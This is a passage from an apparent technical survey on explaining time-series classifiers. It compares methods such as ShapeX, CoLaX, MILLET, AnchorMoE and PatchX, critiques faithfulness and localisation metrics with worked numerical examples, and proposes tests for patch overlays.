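1. Before explaining anything, ShapeX learns a small set of patterns from labelled training series. The training loss rewards patterns that help predict the label, resemble real stretches of signal and differ from each other.
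2. For a new series, it slides each pattern along the signal and measures the match at every step. A softmax across the patterns turns the matches into values that sum to one at each step.
3. The steps where a pattern's value exceeds a threshold become that pattern's segment.
4. ShapeX removes segments by drawing a straight line across them, queries the existing classifier and computes Shapley values.

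Because of the softmax, a high value in step 2 means one pattern fits better than the others, though it may still fit poorly.

Huang and colleagues tested how well attribution methods locate the relevant steps in heart recordings with expert annotations and in artificial series of 800 steps, where the number or type of inserted patterns determines the class. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every relevant step ranks above every irrelevant one. On the two datasets where the number of patterns determines the class, ShapeX scored 0.641 and 0.811, while the next best methods scored 0.476 and 0.639. On the heart recordings, ShapeX scored 0.723, compared with 0.660 for TimeX++, which learns masks. ShapeX also had the best average result in a removal test on more than 100 UCR datasets.

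The straight-line replacement contributed little, since using zeros instead still gave a score of 0.709 on the heart recordings. The learned patterns mattered much more, as the score fell to 0.240 without the part of the loss that makes them resemble real signal. In tests on two other datasets, equal segments also did worse than ShapeX's own segments.

These localisation results are weaker evidence about the classifier than they seem, because ShapeX learns its patterns from the dataset's labels, not from the classifier it explains. In one variant, Huang and colleagues used the pattern matches directly as scores, without segments or Shapley values, and still got 0.698 on the heart recordings. Most of ShapeX's success there apparently comes from finding informative patterns in the data, which it could do even if the classifier used something else. The full method's score also barely changed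 when Huang and colleagues replaced the Transformer being explained with two other networks. They interpret this as robustness, but it would also happen if the classifier had little influence on the result.

To save time, ShapeX scores each segment using only combinations of segments that are connected to it in time, directly or through other segments. The number of classifier calls per segment then grows in proportion to the number of segments. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the result is an approximation.

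In the two-peak example, if A and B are too far apart to count as connected, ShapeX's shortcut always tests each peak with the other missing. Each peak then scores 1 if either is enough to produce the label and 0 if both are needed, instead of its Shapley value of ½ in both cases.

Huang and colleagues also argue that the scores measure the causal effect of each segment on the prediction. Removing a segment is an intervention on the input, but their argument assumes that a segment's effect doesn't depend on which other segments are missing, which is false in both versions of the example. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) extends ShapeX by letting the whole series influence which segments are scored, but it still scores them by removing them.

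## Testing whether the highlighted segments are the ones the classifier used

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues applied four of them to one network's diagnosis of a heart recording and got four very different highlights (*Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, 2023). Nobody can tell just by looking at the highlights which one shows the segments the network used.

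Researchers test highlights in two ways. Faithfulness tests alter the highlighted time steps and measure how the prediction changes. Localisation tests use data with a pattern planted at a known place and check whether the highlight falls on it.

### Removing the top-ranked steps

Most faithfulness tests rank the time steps by score and then remove them in that order. The best-known measure for MILLET is AOPCR, short for "area over the perturbation curve to random". Early and colleagues remove the top 5% of steps, run the network, remove the next 5%, and continue until half of the series is gone. If $F_c(X)$ is the network's output for class $c$ on the full series and $F_c(X_j)$ is the output after $j$ removals, the average drop over $m$ removals is

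$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[F_c(X)-F_c(X_j)\big]$$

They repeat this with three random rankings and subtract the average result. A positive AOPCR means the ranking lowers the output faster than the random rankings do on average.

The 50-step series with one peak can be cut into five segments of ten steps. Suppose a classifier's "anomaly" logit is 4 with the peak and −4 without it, while its "normal" logit is always 0. Removing the segment with the peak lowers the "anomaly" logit by 8, and removing any other segment doesn't change it. If segments are removed one by one in random order, the expected drop from the original logit, averaged over the first four removals, is 4.

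| Rank of the peak segment | Drop after 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | Average drop | AOPCR | Degradation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Last | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.96 |

The degradation score in the last column uses probabilities instead of logits, and compares removing the lowest-ranked steps first with removing the highest-ranked steps first:

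$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(q_j^{\text{lowest first}}-q_j^{\text{highest first}}\big)$$

Here $q_j$ is the probability of the class after $j$ removals, so the score lies between −1 and 1. For AnchorMoE, Xie and colleagues use the Gap measure, which is the same comparison with test-set accuracy instead of class probability. They fill the removed segments with averages from the training data.

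Some papers report deletion and insertion curves instead. A deletion curve plots the classifier's output as steps are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. An insertion curve starts from a series of pure filler and plots the output as steps are restored in the same order. Insertion produces the same series as removing the lowest-ranked steps first, but in reverse order, so the degradation score uses much the same information as the two curves.

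Like explanations based on removal, all of these tests depend on how the network responds to unrealistic inputs. Turbé and colleagues' framework, InterpretTime, addresses this by corrupting a random share of the input during training, so that the network has already been trained on corrupted series before the test. They then corrupt time steps with positive scores, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and plot the change in output against the fraction of the series corrupted. A good ranking gives a large area under the curve when corruption starts from the top and a small area when it starts from the bottom. Their combined score is a harmonic mean, which is low if the ranking fails at either end. Because this training produces a different network, the method can't test a classifier that a factory has already validated.

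Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to train a new network on the altered data. ROAR removes the top-ranked steps from both the training and test sets, then retrains. Xie and colleagues' I(20) measure instead keeps the top 20% of steps, masks the rest and reports the accuracy of a classifier retrained on what remains. Turbé and colleagues object that a network trained on altered data need not use the same features as the original. A retraining test therefore measures how much information about the class the selected steps contain, which may have little to do with which steps the original network used.

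AnchorMoE's results support this objection. On CharacterTrajectories, a random 20% of the steps still gave an accuracy of 0.771 across 20 classes, presumably because a scattered fifth of a pen's path is enough to recognise most letters. AnchorMoE's selection gave 0.938, and FIT, which perturbs the input, gave 0.939. On Heartbeat, random selection (0.693) beat plain gradients (0.649). Xie and colleagues conclude that I(20) can't establish faithfulness on its own. The Gap measure separated the methods on CharacterTrajectories much better, with 0.007 for random selection, 0.499 for FIT and 0.620 for AnchorMoE.

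### Comparing the ranking with a planted pattern

If $n$ steps belong to the planted pattern, a perfect ranking puts them in the first $n$ places. NDCG@n, or normalised discounted cumulative gain, measures how close a ranking comes to this, with more weight on the top places:

$$\text{NDCG@}n=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j/\log_2(j+1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(j+1)}$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if the step in place $j$ belongs to the pattern and 0 otherwise.

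AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on the whole ranking. Precision is the share of selected steps that belong to the pattern, and recall is the share of the pattern that has been selected. Both change as more steps are selected down the ranking. A common way to compute AUPRC is to average the precision at each rank where a pattern step appears.

Suppose the pattern fills two of five segments:

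| Places of the two pattern segments | NDCG@2 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

NDCG@2 ignores everything below second place, so it doesn't distinguish the second row from the third.

A random ranking scores above zero on both measures. Its expected NDCG@n equals the share of steps in the pattern, and its AUPRC is close to that share. A score of 0.4 is therefore poor if the pattern covers 40% of the series and quite good if it covers 2%. One can correct for this by subtracting the chance level from the score and dividing by one minus the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect.

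### Scores for MILLET, SEA-Net and AnchorMoE

Early and colleagues compared MILLET's built-in scores with class activation maps and SHAP on WebTraffic, where they had planted the patterns themselves. Each cell gives AOPCR and then NDCG@n:

| Explanation | FCN | ResNet | InceptionTime | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation map | 12.8 / 0.532 | 21.0 / 0.582 | 12.5 / 0.707 | 15.4 / 0.607 |
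| SHAP | 2.0 / 0.283 | 0.0 / 0.257 | −4.0 / 0.259 | −0.7 / 0.266 |
| MILLET, best pooling rule | 14.5 / 0.540 | 24.9 / 0.591 | 13.2 / 0.704 | 17.5 / 0.612 |
| MILLET, instance pooling | 12.8 / 0.540 | 23.1 / 0.584 | 13.2 / 0.704 | 16.4 / 0.609 |

MILLET's best scores beat those of class activation maps in every comparison except localisation with InceptionTime, where the maps scored 0.707 and MILLET scored 0.704. Early and colleagues attribute this to MILLET highlighting fewer time steps. For example, when traffic was cut to almost zero for a while, MILLET mainly marked the start and end of the cut and left out the middle, which also counts as part of the planted pattern.

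MILLET's advantage is smaller than the averages suggest. The "best pooling rule" row reports the best result from four rules, chosen separately for each network and each measure. Using instance pooling for every network gives an average NDCG@n of 0.609, almost the same as the 0.607 for class activation maps. InceptionTime with conjunctive pooling, MILLET's most accurate version on the UCR archive, scored 11.1 and 0.694, worse than class activation maps on both measures.

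The comparison also applied class activation maps to the original networks, which use ordinary averaging, but SHAP to MILLET's own networks. Since MILLET's final layer is linear, instance pooling ranks the steps exactly as a class activation map of the same network would. The differences between the instance pooling and class activation map rows must therefore come from chance in training or from the networks, which differ in padding, position signals and dropout. They don't show that one kind of explanation is better.

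The comparison with SHAP is fairer in this respect, but SHAP estimated 1,008 scores, one per time step, from only 500 random combinations. Early and colleagues left out versions of SHAP that group steps into segments because they give coarser explanations. The result is a good reason not to run SHAP on a thousand separate steps with so few samples, but it isn't evidence against using SHAP with 20 or 30 segments.

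The 85 UCR datasets have no planted patterns, so only AOPCR could be used on them. Conjunctive pooling averaged 5.76 and class activation maps averaged 5.71. Attention weights by themselves scored 0.35, probably because they are the same for every class.

SEA-Net has a clearer lead in localisation. Rehman and Mondal report an average NDCG@n of 0.765 on WebTraffic, against 0.681 for MILLET with the same training. Both figures varied by only about 0.013 between runs. Part of the gain seems to come from averaging only the strongest evidence. When they reduced only the share of steps kept, from all of them to 10%, NDCG@n rose from 0.722 to 0.755, although each figure comes from a single run. A new dataset with planted patterns would be a better test, given SEA-Net's home advantage on WebTraffic.

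Xie and colleagues built four artificial datasets for AnchorMoE. Each series has 128 steps, four channels and background noise, with one or two planted patterns of 16 steps that determine the class. The datasets differ in what else the series contain. The table gives AUPRC:

| Dataset | Patterns that define the class | Other added signal | Random | Best rival | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
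| Localized-Context | One | Weak offset that depends on the class | 0.199 | 0.353 | 0.584 |
| Composition-Context | Two | The same kind of offset | 0.389 | 0.510 | 0.643 |
| Distractor | Two | One strong but irrelevant pattern | 0.392 | 0.734 | 0.799 |
| Multi-Distractor | Two | Three irrelevant patterns | 0.396 | 0.657 | 0.746 |

AnchorMoE scored highest on all four datasets, with its largest leads on the two that contain an offset. But the offset depends on the class, so a classifier can use it to predict the label, and the answer key doesn't mark it. If a network did use the offset, a faithful explanation would score lower for highlighting it. Plain gradients scored 0.148 on Localized-Context, below random ranking. They may have explained the network badly or correctly shown that it relied on the offset.

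Xie and colleagues don't specify which network the rival methods were explaining. If it wasn't AnchorMoE, the table compares explanations of different models, and AnchorMoE's lead could come partly from its network relying more on the planted patterns. The same doubt applies to AnchorMoE's Gap scores, which were the best on all seven real datasets tested and beat FIT's by 0.03 to 0.12.

### Why a high removal score can mislead

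AOPCR depends on the scale of the logits, which is not fixed. In the five-segment example, doubling every logit raises the best AOPCR from 4 to 8 without changing any ranking or label. The same change raises the degradation score only from 0.96 to 1.00.

Rehman and Mondal found this problem in practice. They trained MILLET's network on WebTraffic once with their own, shorter training recipe and once with MILLET's. The average AOPCR was 2.46 with the shorter recipe and 12.06 with the longer one. But NDCG@n was lower with the longer recipe, at 0.643 compared with 0.681, so the network with the much higher AOPCR was slightly worse at locating the planted patterns.

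They attribute this to the training budget, since longer training makes a network more confident. But the recipes also differ in other ways. Rehman and Mondal stop training early when progress stalls, and they use label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target probability below 1. With their setting of 0.13 and ten classes, the usual form of label smoothing gives targets of 0.883 for the correct class and 0.013 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit is about 4.2 above the rest, whereas with ordinary targets, training keeps pushing the logits apart for as long as it continues. Label smoothing may therefore explain much of the 4.9-fold difference, though the warning about AOPCR holds whichever explanation is right.

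Using the same recipe for every model doesn't fully solve the problem. With Rehman and Mondal's recipe and conjunctive pooling, AOPCR ranked three networks in exactly the opposite order to NDCG@n:

| Network | AOPCR | NDCG@n |
|---|---|---|
| FCN | 3.83 | 0.533 |
| ResNet | 2.95 | 0.554 |
| InceptionTime | 2.46 | 0.681 |

The FCN and ResNet figures come from single runs. Papers also calculate AOPCR differently. Rehman and Mondal's formula stops after 10% of the series, replaces time steps with the series average and doesn't subtract the result for random rankings, so its values aren't comparable with MILLET's.

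Using probabilities fixes the problem of scale, but other problems remain. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) calculated degradation scores for five attribution methods and two networks on FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices. They used up to 300 test series per class and replaced up to half of each series in steps of 2%.

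For InceptionTime on FordA, with segments scored by occlusion and replaced with zeros, the average degradation score was 0.205. The class-adjusted score, which subtracts half the difference between the two classes' averages, was −0.001. With equal numbers from each class, these figures imply that one class averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero, so the ranking looked good for one class but no better than its reverse for the other. Nearly all the effect came from one class on FordB too. The replacements with the best average scores often had the largest differences between classes.

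The running example suggests why this happens. If a classifier detects peaks, removing parts of a normal series leaves it normal, so every overlay of that series gets a degradation score of about zero, regardless of its quality. Baer and colleagues similarly suspect that networks associate certain replacement values with particular classes, so overwriting a segment can confirm a prediction instead of weakening it.

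An average over the test set therefore depends on the set's class balance. If the sensitive class averages 0.41 and the other class averages 0, the test set would score 0.37 when 90% of its series belong to the sensitive class and 0.04 when 10% do, even though the overlays are equally good in both cases. The choice of replacement values can even change the sign of the result. On Wafer, the same occlusion scores for InceptionTime received 0.278 when the replacement was zeros and −0.204 when it was random noise.

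In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) checked removal tests against planted patterns. They built eight two-class datasets from series of 150 steps, each with a level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend at a random position in noise. The two classes differed in the pattern's amplitude (1 or 2) in four datasets and in its length (30 or 60 steps) in the other four. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime on 1,000 series per dataset and tested three attribution methods on 300. The networks were over 90% accurate, except for InceptionTime on the pulses that differed in amplitude.

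Localisation, measured by AUPRC corrected for chance, was better for the class with the stronger or longer pattern on seven of the eight datasets. So attribution methods can be better for one class than for another, even apart from any effect of the test. But the class with the better localisation score often had the worse degradation score, and the two measures were only weakly correlated.

This makes sense for the patterns of different length. Overwriting half of a 60-step pattern makes the series resemble the other class, so the prediction can easily change. Overwriting part of a 30-step pattern makes it even shorter, which doesn't make the series look more like the class with long patterns. The highlight may be in the right place in both cases, but it would score well on the removal test only in the first.

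### A faithful overlay can mark the wrong segment

Localisation tests can't replace faithfulness tests because, as Turbé and colleagues point out, a network may need only part of the planted pattern, or may use information outside it. The network probably needs only part of the traffic cut, since the cut's start and end may be enough to identify it. If so, an overlay that marked the whole cut would score better on localisation but describe the network less accurately.

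To put numbers on the earlier case of a recording fault, suppose one appears in the fifth segment of every anomalous series in the five-segment example. The peak is still in the third segment, but the classifier has learned to use only the fault, with logits of 4 and −4 as before. The answer key marks the peak:

| Overlay | NDCG@1 | AOPCR |
|---|---|---|
| Peak ranked first, fault last | 1 | −4 |
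| Fault ranked first | 0 | 4 |

Someone who tested only localisation would choose the overlay that hides the fault. Test accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake either if the fault also appears in the test set.

Built-in explanations don't prevent this. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that such an explanation can accurately show that a model relies on background noise. A localisation score measures the combined performance of the network and its explanation, so either could be at fault when the score is low. One way to tell is to erase the planted pattern from the test series. If the predictions don't change, the network probably wasn't using the pattern, or had enough other evidence without it.

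### Testing a patch overlay

None of these comparisons includes PatchX, so there are no published scores for its overlay. The following checks suit PatchX and similar classifiers, and should all use series the classifier did not train on.

1. **Change everything outside the patch.** Run the leak test described earlier on the whole pipeline, including any normalisation. Keep the raw values of one patch, replace all of its surroundings at once with signal from another series, preferably of a different class, and check that the patch's class probabilities stay the same apart from rounding. Repeating the check with the replacement made after normalisation shows whether the leak comes from the normalisation or the network.

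2. **Replace the votes.** PatchX's label depends on the patches' votes, so one can test the overlay without overwriting any signal. Replace the votes of the top-ranked patches with typical votes from normal series, then do the same for the lowest-ranked patches and for random ones. With the linear second stage worked out earlier for the 50-step example, replacing the two peak votes moves the score from 1 to −1 and flips the label, while replacing flat votes changes nothing. If the patches with the tallest bars have no more effect than random ones, the display shows confident patches but not decisive ones.

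3. **Overwrite the signal.** Replacing votes doesn't test whether the network responds to the highlighted signal. Overwrite the highest-ranked steps and recompute every patch that overlaps them. Then do the same with equally many of the lowest-ranked steps and of random ones. Use at least two kinds of replacement and report the change in probability separately for each class. If normal series don't respond to any removal, the test has nothing to say about their overlays. Pasting in a stretch from an anomalous series can then show whether the label and the overlay respond to new evidence.

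4. **Plant a pattern, then plant a giveaway.** Train the same pipeline on artificial series in which only a known pattern separates the classes. Confirm that erasing the pattern changes the label, and only then calculate NDCG@n or AUPRC, along with the score for random rankings. Next, build a second dataset in which every anomalous series also has a small pulse near the start. If erasing the pulse changes the predictions, the overlay should mark the pulse, even though an engineer would call it the wrong segment.

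5. **Repeat the training, and compare methods on one network.** Train the classifier several times and check that the results of the earlier steps hold. If SHAP or occlusion is the alternative, apply it to the same trained PatchX model, including the second stage.

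## Reasoning that segment scores cannot show

A patch overlay that passes all of these tests still gives only one number per segment and class. Some labels depend on things these numbers can't show, such as which of two patterns came first or whether two distant bumps match.

### The same patterns in opposite order

Suppose two classes are equally common, and every series in class 1 contains pattern A followed by pattern B, while every series in class 2 contains B followed by A. A patch containing A is equally likely to come from either class, as is a patch containing B or a flat patch. If a patch classifier has no information about position, the best it can do is give every patch a probability of 0.5, and no second stage can recover the label from those scores.

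The problem disappears if each pattern has a fixed position in each class, for example if A always starts at step 10 in class 1 and step 30 in class 2. A classifier with access to the patch's position can then give A a score of 1.0 for the right class.

Many cases lie in between. Suppose a series has five slots and the two patterns fall into two different slots at random, in the order their class requires. The best possible scores for class 1 are:

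| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch contains A | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Patch contains B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If A is in slot $i$ and B is in slot $j$, their scores sum to $1+(j-i)/4$, which is above 1 exactly when A comes first. The three flat slots add a constant 1.5. A classifier that sums the probabilities can therefore get every label right, although no patch contains both patterns. PatchX's votes can preserve the order in the same way. When both patterns come late, A's vote is for class 2 and B's is for class 1 in either order, but the later pattern's vote is stronger. This works only if the probabilities are accurate enough to preserve the difference.

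With A in slot 4 and B in slot 5, the series belongs to class 1 because A comes before B. But A scores only 0.25 for that class, so a reader of the overlay would still wrongly conclude that A counts against the label.

Lee and colleagues built two artificial datasets. In one, the class depends on whether an upward peak comes before or after a downward one. In the other, it depends on whether the two peaks are 20 or 50 steps apart. They tested four shapelet classifiers with shapelets 11 steps long, the same length as each peak. Accuracy was between 52% and 53% on the order dataset and between 50% and 55% on the distance dataset, where guessing gives 50%. These classifiers ignore where in the series each shapelet matches best. They can reach perfect accuracy with shapelets long enough to span both peaks, but then the shapelet no longer shows which parts matter.

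INSHAPE avoids this trade-off by setting the unselected segments to zero and passing the rest, in their original positions, to an InceptionTime network. It selected only the peaks and classified the series more accurately. But two highlighted peaks look the same whether the network used their order, the distance between them, or only their presence.

Methods that score time steps can also take order into account. Early and colleagues required MILLET to account for the order of time points. With conjunctive pooling, the attention weight depends on position, so the same pattern can count for more in one place than in another, as the five-slot example requires. Chen and colleagues designed TimeMIL's pooling to use order and prove that order can carry information. In their example, a product takes a second test only if it passes the first. The entropy of the two results is 0.70 bits with the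 tests in one order and 1.16 bits with the order reversed. These designs can improve the prediction, but a reader still can't tell from the time-step weights that order was the reason for it.

A more direct test is to swap the two patterns and leave the rest of the input unchanged. If the label changes, the classifier probably uses their order, provided the cuts don't create jumps. *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models* (2021) describes a similar test that shuffles the values of one input variable within a window and checks whether the classifier's loss rises. But shuffling single values also destroys the patterns, so moving A and B as intact blocks is a better test of whether their order matters.

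Order may matter less often in the standard benchmarks than expected. *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark* (2025) rearranged the time steps of every series in a dataset in the same random way, and found that accuracy did not fall significantly on many UCR datasets. But this test preserves some information about order, because step 10 moves to the same new place in every series, and a classifier can still learn that a high value there indicates class 1. If A and B have fixed positions in a dataset, accuracy could therefore stay the same after the rearrangement even though the classes differ only in the order of the patterns.

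### Whether two distant bumps match

Suppose each series has one bump early and one late, and each bump points up or down with equal probability. The label is "same" if both point the same way and "different" otherwise. Each kind of bump, such as an early upward one, is equally common in both classes. The best score for every patch is therefore 0.5, even when the classifier is given the patch's position.

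Adding up contributions can't help here, unlike in the order example. Let $f$ be the contribution of the early bump and $g$ that of the late one, with subscripts for up and down, and include any constant in $f$. If a positive total means "same", a correct classifier needs

$$f_{u}+g_{u}>0,\quad f_{d}+g_{d}>0,\quad f_{u}+g_{d}<0,\quad f_{d}+g_{u}<0$$

Together, the first two conditions require $f_u+f_d+g_u+g_d$ to be positive, and the last two require the same sum to be negative. No contributions satisfy all four, so a sum of independent terms must get at least one combination wrong. Models such as AnchorMoE can avoid this limit because their terms can depend on the rest of the series.

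An ordinary network may learn the rule easily, and one can explain its output by removing segments. Suppose its output for the correct class is 1 with both bumps present and 0.5 if either or both are missing. Removing one bump lowers the output by 0.5, and each bump has a Shapley value of 0.25. These scores are the same for all four combinations of directions. They show that both bumps matter, but not that the network compares them.

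One reply is to score pairs of segments as well. With $v$ as the classifier's output when only the listed segments remain, the interaction of A and B is

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing)$$

For two matching bumps, the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, whereas it would be zero if their effects added up. It is −1 when either of two peaks is enough for the label and 1 when both are needed, so it distinguishes two cases that have the same Shapley values. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) develops a related idea for integrated gradients and points out that an interaction is a property of the model's behaviour, not a correlation between the inputs.

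Pair scores take more work to compute and read than segment scores. Thirty segments have 435 pairs, and a relation among three segments may not appear in any pair's score. An interaction of 0.5 also doesn't show what the relation is. To learn that the network checks whether the bumps match, someone has to turn one bump upside down and see the label change.

### Trend, rhythm and spacing

Some classes depend on a property of the whole series. Suppose one class has a slow upward trend that raises the signal by 1 over 500 steps, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. A slope fitted to the whole series is about 6.5 times its standard error, so the trend is easy to detect. A slope fitted to a single ten-step patch is about 0.02 times its standard error. Averaging the slopes of 50 such patches raises this to 0.13, which is still far too small to detect the trend.

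The missing information is in the patches' average levels, which are higher late in the series than early. The usual estimate of a slope is proportional to $\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,x_t$, where $x_t$ is the value at step $t$ and $\bar t$ is the middle of the series. It has one term per time step, so a classifier that adds up contributions and knows their positions can detect the trend. But if the series has a mean of zero, the largest contributions come from its two ends. An engineer might look there for two separate events when the reason for the label is the gradual rise between them.

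Classifiers that rely on rhythm pose a different problem. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) used two classes of pure waves, one with frequencies around 1 Hz and the other around 4 Hz. They built a small network by hand, so they knew how it worked. One filter lets through frequencies below 2.5 Hz, the other lets through those above it, and the network averages the positive part of each filter's output. When they applied integrated gradients to the time steps, the highlights came and went at regular intervals along the wave, but they didn't make clear how the input led to the output.

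Their solution is to score the components of the signal instead of its time steps. A transform $T$ turns the series into components $z$, such as the strength of each frequency, and its inverse $T^{-1}$ turns them back into a series. When the components are real numbers, the score of component $i$ is

$$(z_i-\hat z_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(T^{-1}(z))}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z=\hat z+\tau(z-\hat z)}\,d\tau$$

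where $f$ is the network and $\hat z$ contains the components of a neutral baseline. They also derive a version for complex numbers, which the Fourier transform needs. The scores add up to the difference between the output for the series and the output for the baseline. In the example with two frequencies, the whole score goes to the 1 Hz component for one class and to the 4 Hz component for the other.

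They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. In a recording where the estimate was off by less than one beat per minute, the highest scores were at the true heart rate and at twice that frequency. In another, where it was off by 27 beats per minute, the high scores were at frequencies unrelated to the heart. A patch overlay would have trouble showing this difference because the heartbeat and the interference can occupy the same stretch of signal.

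Deleting the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimated heart rate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time steps. The comparison is not quite fair because each frequency component extends over the entire recording. Deleting a few can remove the rhythm altogether, while deleting 3% of the time steps leaves most heartbeats intact. The result still supports the idea that the network relies on information that isn't located at any particular moment.

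Frequency scores don't show when something happened, and the user has to choose the transform. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poor choice can produce clean-looking but misleading results. A network may also use both a local shape and a rhythm. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) proposes a test for this, based on the principle that one feature can't be narrowly concentrated in both time and frequency. If the time scores and the frequency scores are both narrowly concentrated, they probably refer to different features, and neither set is complete. The test can give false alarms. In one network it was positive for series that contained only a frequency feature, because the network had linked an irrelevant part of the signal to a class.

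If a patch is long enough to contain a whole cycle, a patch classifier can recognise the rhythm directly, but then nearly every patch scores high and the overlay colours the whole series. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), which explains large networks for brain recordings, shows a healthy person's recording in which the highest-scoring patches of two channels are spread evenly over time. It concludes that the network didn't rely heavily on any single stretch. That is plausible, but an attribution method that failed to find the evidence could also produce an even spread.

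Longer patches make spacing easier to handle but reduce resolution, and accuracy can depend heavily on patch length, as the results on FordA showed. Spinnato and colleagues use pieces with gaps between the observations, which can cover a long stretch without including every step. Ten observations taken every five steps span 46 steps, enough to reach both of the closer peaks in the distance dataset. However, such a piece can miss a very short spike, and a score for ten scattered points is harder to interpret than one for a solid patch.

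### When the same pattern means different things

A sudden spike in heart rate may be alarming at rest and normal during exercise. Zhang and colleagues designed CoLaX for such cases, arguing that existing methods score each local pattern largely without regard to the series around it. CoLaX explains a finished classifier as follows:

1. Like ShapeX, it learns a few short patterns and matches them to a new series at every step.
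2. A second network summarises the whole series. From this summary, CoLaX computes a weight $w_k$ between 0 and 1 for each pattern $k$, so the same pattern can have different weights in different series.
3. It compares each part of the series with a few learned types of context and computes $c_t$, also between 0 and 1, which is high where the series clearly fits one of them.
4. It adjusts the match $A_{t,k}$ of pattern $k$ at step $t$ to
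$$A^{\text{ctx}}_{t,k}=w_k\,A_{t,k}\,(1+\alpha c_t)$$
where $\alpha$ controls the effect of $c_t$. Stretches where the adjusted match exceeds a threshold become the segments.
5. It scores these segments by removing them, as ShapeX does.

Suppose the threshold and $\alpha$ are both 0.5, and a spike has a match of 0.7 with $c_t$ at 0.4. If the spike pattern has a weight of 0.9 in a resting series, the adjusted match is 0.76 and the spike becomes a segment. If the weight is 0.4 during exercise, the adjusted match is 0.34, which is below the threshold, so CoLaX never tests the spike.

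Zhang and colleagues tested CoLaX on the four artificial datasets that Huang and colleagues had built for ShapeX. The scores are AUPRC:

| What determines the class | Height of the patterns | ShapeX | CoLaX | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns | Like the background | 0.641 | 0.933 | 46% |
| Number of patterns | Higher | 0.811 | 0.977 | 20% |
| Type of pattern | Like the background | 0.610 | 0.723 | 19% |
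| Type of pattern | Higher | 0.679 | 0.920 | 35% |

The average relative gain is 30%, or about 0.20 in AUPRC. This is a large improvement in localisation, but the datasets don't suit CoLaX's purpose well because their classes don't depend on a trend or a state such as rest or exercise. When the type of pattern determines the class, a pattern should mean the same thing in every series. Some classes depend instead on the number of patterns, so the other patterns in the series provide a form of context.

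Other experiments support using context, though less strongly than they seem to. Giving each pattern one fixed weight for all series lowered average AUPRC from 0.888 to 0.637. On the dataset in the first row, removing CoLaX's context network lowered AUPRC from 0.933 to 0.290. But ShapeX, which also has no context network, scored 0.641 on that dataset. Because the reduced version of CoLaX does worse there than a method designed to work without context, comparing the two versions of CoLaX exaggerates the benefit of context.

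The gains on real data were much smaller. On heart recordings, CoLaX had an AUPRC of 0.741, compared with 0.723 for ShapeX, but did worse on two related measures. No method was consistently best on the 36 UCR datasets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that CoLaX's advantage is clearest on artificial data with many repeated patterns. Like ShapeX, CoLaX also has the weakness that it learns its patterns independently of the classifier.

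The final overlay doesn't show how context changed a pattern's meaning. It has one value per time step, and CoLaX drops the sign, so a spike that supports the label looks the same as one that counts against it. One could test the effect of context directly by pasting the same spike into several series recorded at rest and during exercise, and measuring the change in the classifier's logit each time. If the logit rose by 3 at rest and didn't change during exercise, that would be good evidence that the classifier treats the spike differently depending on context.

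### Can a patch model explain another classifier?

A patch classifier's overlay explains the label that classifier gives. It may not explain why a more complex classifier gives the same label, because two classifiers can agree for different reasons. Mercier and colleagues found that PatchX and an ordinary convolutional network had similar accuracy, but this is little evidence about whether they used the same parts of the signal.

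The best evidence on this comes from images. Brendel and Bethge compared BagNet, which adds up evidence from small squares of an image, with several ordinary networks. BagNet's logits had a correlation with those of VGG-16, a widely used image network, of 0.70 with squares 9 pixels wide, 0.79 with 17 pixels and 0.88 with 33 pixels. As they point out, this is only a first hint, because it doesn't show how either network reached its output. Two accurate classifiers trained on the same labels would have correlated logits anyway.

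They then tested whether VGG-16 relies on how the parts of a picture are arranged, using an algorithm that scrambles the picture while roughly preserving its local features. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 79.4%, a modest loss given that the scrambled pictures are much harder for people to recognise. The algorithm doesn't work for ResNet or DenseNet, two deeper kinds of network, so the result may not apply to them.

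BagNet's heatmaps can also help find the parts of an image that other networks need. Masking the 100 small squares that the 17-pixel BagNet rated highest reduced VGG-16's average probability for its leading class to 0.151, compared with 0.162 for DeepLIFT, the best of four attribution methods applied to VGG-16 itself. For DenseNet-169, the figures were 0.326 and 0.423. A patch model can therefore suggest where another classifier's evidence is, sometimes better than a method with full access to that classifier. The higher remaining probability for DenseNet-169 suggests that deeper networks depend less on a few small parts.

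For time series, a patch overlay is safest to use as a hypothesis about the other classifier, to be checked with a removal test on that classifier. Training the patch model on the other classifier's outputs instead of the true labels would make the two more comparable. If the patch model still fails to match those outputs on many series, the other classifier may be using order, relations or context that the patch model can't represent.

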